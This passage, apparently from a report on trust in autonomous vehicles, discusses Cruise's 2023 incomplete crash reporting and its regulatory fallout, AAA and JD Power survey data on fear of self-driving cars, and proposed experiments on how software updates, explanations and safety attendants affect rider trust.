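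### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) before it stopped. She was seriously injured.

Federal rules require crash reports to include what happened after the impact. NHTSA found that Cruise omitted the dragging from two reports, which were due within one day and ten days of the crash, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise disclosed the dragging in an updated report the following month. It maintained that it had conducted a reasonable, good-faith review. In September 2024, Cruise reached a settlement with NHTSA that included a $1.5 million penalty. According to Insurance Journal (2024), Cruise also had to report regularly on its operations and meet NHTSA officials every quarter.

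By then Cruise had long lost its permission to operate without drivers in California. Luu, who summarised the report to the boards of Cruise and its owner, General Motors, writes that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the permit on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. Chapman (2024) reports in *NHTSA* that California regulators said the cars were a danger to public safety, and that Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide.

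The crash revealed a weakness in how Cruise's system behaved after an impact. Cruise left that behavior out of its early reports, which cast doubt on everything else it had reported, and that doubt can do more damage than the weakness. If outsiders suspect that a company reports only half its injury crashes, the highest injury crash rate consistent with a record of no reported injuries doubles. Cruise did report the collision, so a simple count would have included it, but the early reports would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge how the car responds to an injured person.

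National surveys show no sign that the case frightened the public. The table gives the share of US drivers who told the motoring organisation AAA that they were afraid of self-driving cars. The figures come from Hawkins's *Self-driving car crashes put a dent in consumer trust, poll says*, Carlist's *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise* and F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

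| AAA survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| 2018, after two fatal crashes | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023, before the Cruise crash | 68% |
| 2024, after the Cruise crash | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Kelley Blue Book gives the 2025 survey a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points. If the other surveys were about as precise, a change between two of them means little unless it is at least about six points. The rise in 2018 and the even larger one in 2023, which came before the Cruise crash, are big enough, but the small fall afterwards is not. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a similarly small change in its confidence index, from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in both 2024 and 2026.

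Annual national surveys could easily miss a shock that was brief or confined to San Francisco. Still, Guirado and colleagues found high trust in that region less than three years later. Either people there recovered their trust or they never blamed other companies for what Cruise did. Cruise's driverless service ended because regulators, who had depended on the company's reports, lost trust in it.

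Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher who works with JD Power on the index, argues that trust requires transparent performance data and clear accountability as well as better engineering. The index gives his argument some support. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%, but confidence did not change, so teaching people what the technology is doesn't seem to be enough to raise it.

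### When the car changes its behaviour

People learn to predict a car from how it has driven before. In Guangzhou, 12 of the participants gave 26 explanations for a fall in trust, and the main reason was that the car had not done what they expected. One lost trust when it didn't slow down on a hill, and another after a lane change that made no sense to him. Two participants who had expected sudden manoeuvres from a robotaxi said these did not affect their trust.

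An update creates such mismatches even when it improves the driving. If the old version always waited behind parked vans and the new one passes them, a driver used to waiting may take over when the car is halfway past one. An update that makes the driving worse is more dangerous. A driver who has watched the car slow down for the same bend 200 times has good reason to trust it there. If the new version takes the bend too fast, the same trust becomes misuse.

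The 18 robotaxi users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) valued the cars' consistent driving and standardised rides. A fixed release changes every car at a known time, so the company can tell passengers what changed. With on-vehicle learning, someone who takes a different robotaxi each morning might never know what to expect.

This is an inference from single rides and interviews. None of the studies and surveys in this section measured trust before and after a software update. A developer could do so cheaply by asking the same drivers to predict what the car will do in ten filmed situations, before the update and a week after it. Wrong predictions would show where drivers' trust had become outdated.

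Trust can also grow faster than safety. In *Do you trust me?*, an experimenter in the back seat secretly played the part of the automation. After only a couple of hours on public roads, most drivers did not intervene when the car swerved to avoid a hazard that suddenly came into view. The paper interprets this as a sign of trust, but the drivers were not asked about trust, and some may have been too surprised to act.

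An update could make the driver's attention fade faster. Suppose it makes the steering noticeably smoother and halves the number of dangerous errors, from one every 1,000 km to one every 2,000 km. The driver feels the smoother steering on the first day. But over two weeks at 40 km a day, the chance of seeing no dangerous error is 57% with the old version and 76% with the new one, so two weeks without an error is little evidence that the car has become safer. A driver who starts to look away because the car feels so much better is reacting mostly to the steering rather than to the drop in errors.

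Explanations might help people judge how much to trust the car. The Guangzhou robotaxi had a screen that showed its planned path and the objects around it, and some participants trusted the car more when they saw that it had detected a motorcycle. But more than half of the 36 comments about the screen were negative, for example because it drew bicycles and much larger tricycles identically. A passenger who can see a ladder sticking out of a van, but no ladder on the screen, has a good reason to trust the car less.

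A higher trust rating is a poor measure of whether an explanation works. A better experiment would use simulation to show people the same kind of explanation with a good driving policy and a deliberately weak one. If trust rises for both, the explanation is only raising trust, regardless of how well the policy drives. If trust rises for the good policy and falls for the weak one, the explanation is helping people calibrate their trust.

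Requests for help, as in ThriftyDAgger and SAGE, could raise or lower a supervisor's trust. Each request is a reminder that the system has limits, but the supervisor may also learn to assume the car is safe whenever it isn't asking for help. As an invented example, suppose the car asks for help before 90 of 100 dangerous errors. A supervisor who waits for requests and catches almost nothing else stops about 90, while one who has never had any requests and watches closely might stop 95. None of the ride studies above tested how requests from the car affect trust.

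### Reassurance or protection?

An attendant may make passengers trust the car because he can prevent a crash, or because they find an employee's presence comforting. A robotaxi company could measure these two effects separately, without deceiving anyone, in cars already approved for driverless service. It would randomly assign passengers to ride alone, with an employee who tells them he cannot affect the driving, or with one who can take over.

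If the employee who can't intervene raises trust as much as the one who can, passengers are responding to having someone with them. With about 140 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference in trust on a seven-point scale, assuming that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. One company could run it in a few weeks, whereas measuring a supervisor's effect on injuries would take tens of millions of miles of driving.

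Even if passengers value the ability to intervene, they may be wrong about how much it protects them. To test this, the company would also have to estimate how many crashes its supervisors prevent and tell passengers the result. Suppose supervisors prevent half of all crashes in one city and almost none in another. Passengers with calibrated trust would mind losing the supervisor much more in the first city. If they mind equally in both, supervision mainly reassures them.

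Tesla's removal of its safety monitors in Austin offered a rougher test. The company could have surveyed riders there before and after the monitors left, and riders in the Bay Area, where the monitors stayed, on the same dates. If trust fell only in Austin and crashes did not rise, that would suggest the monitors had mostly served to reassure riders.
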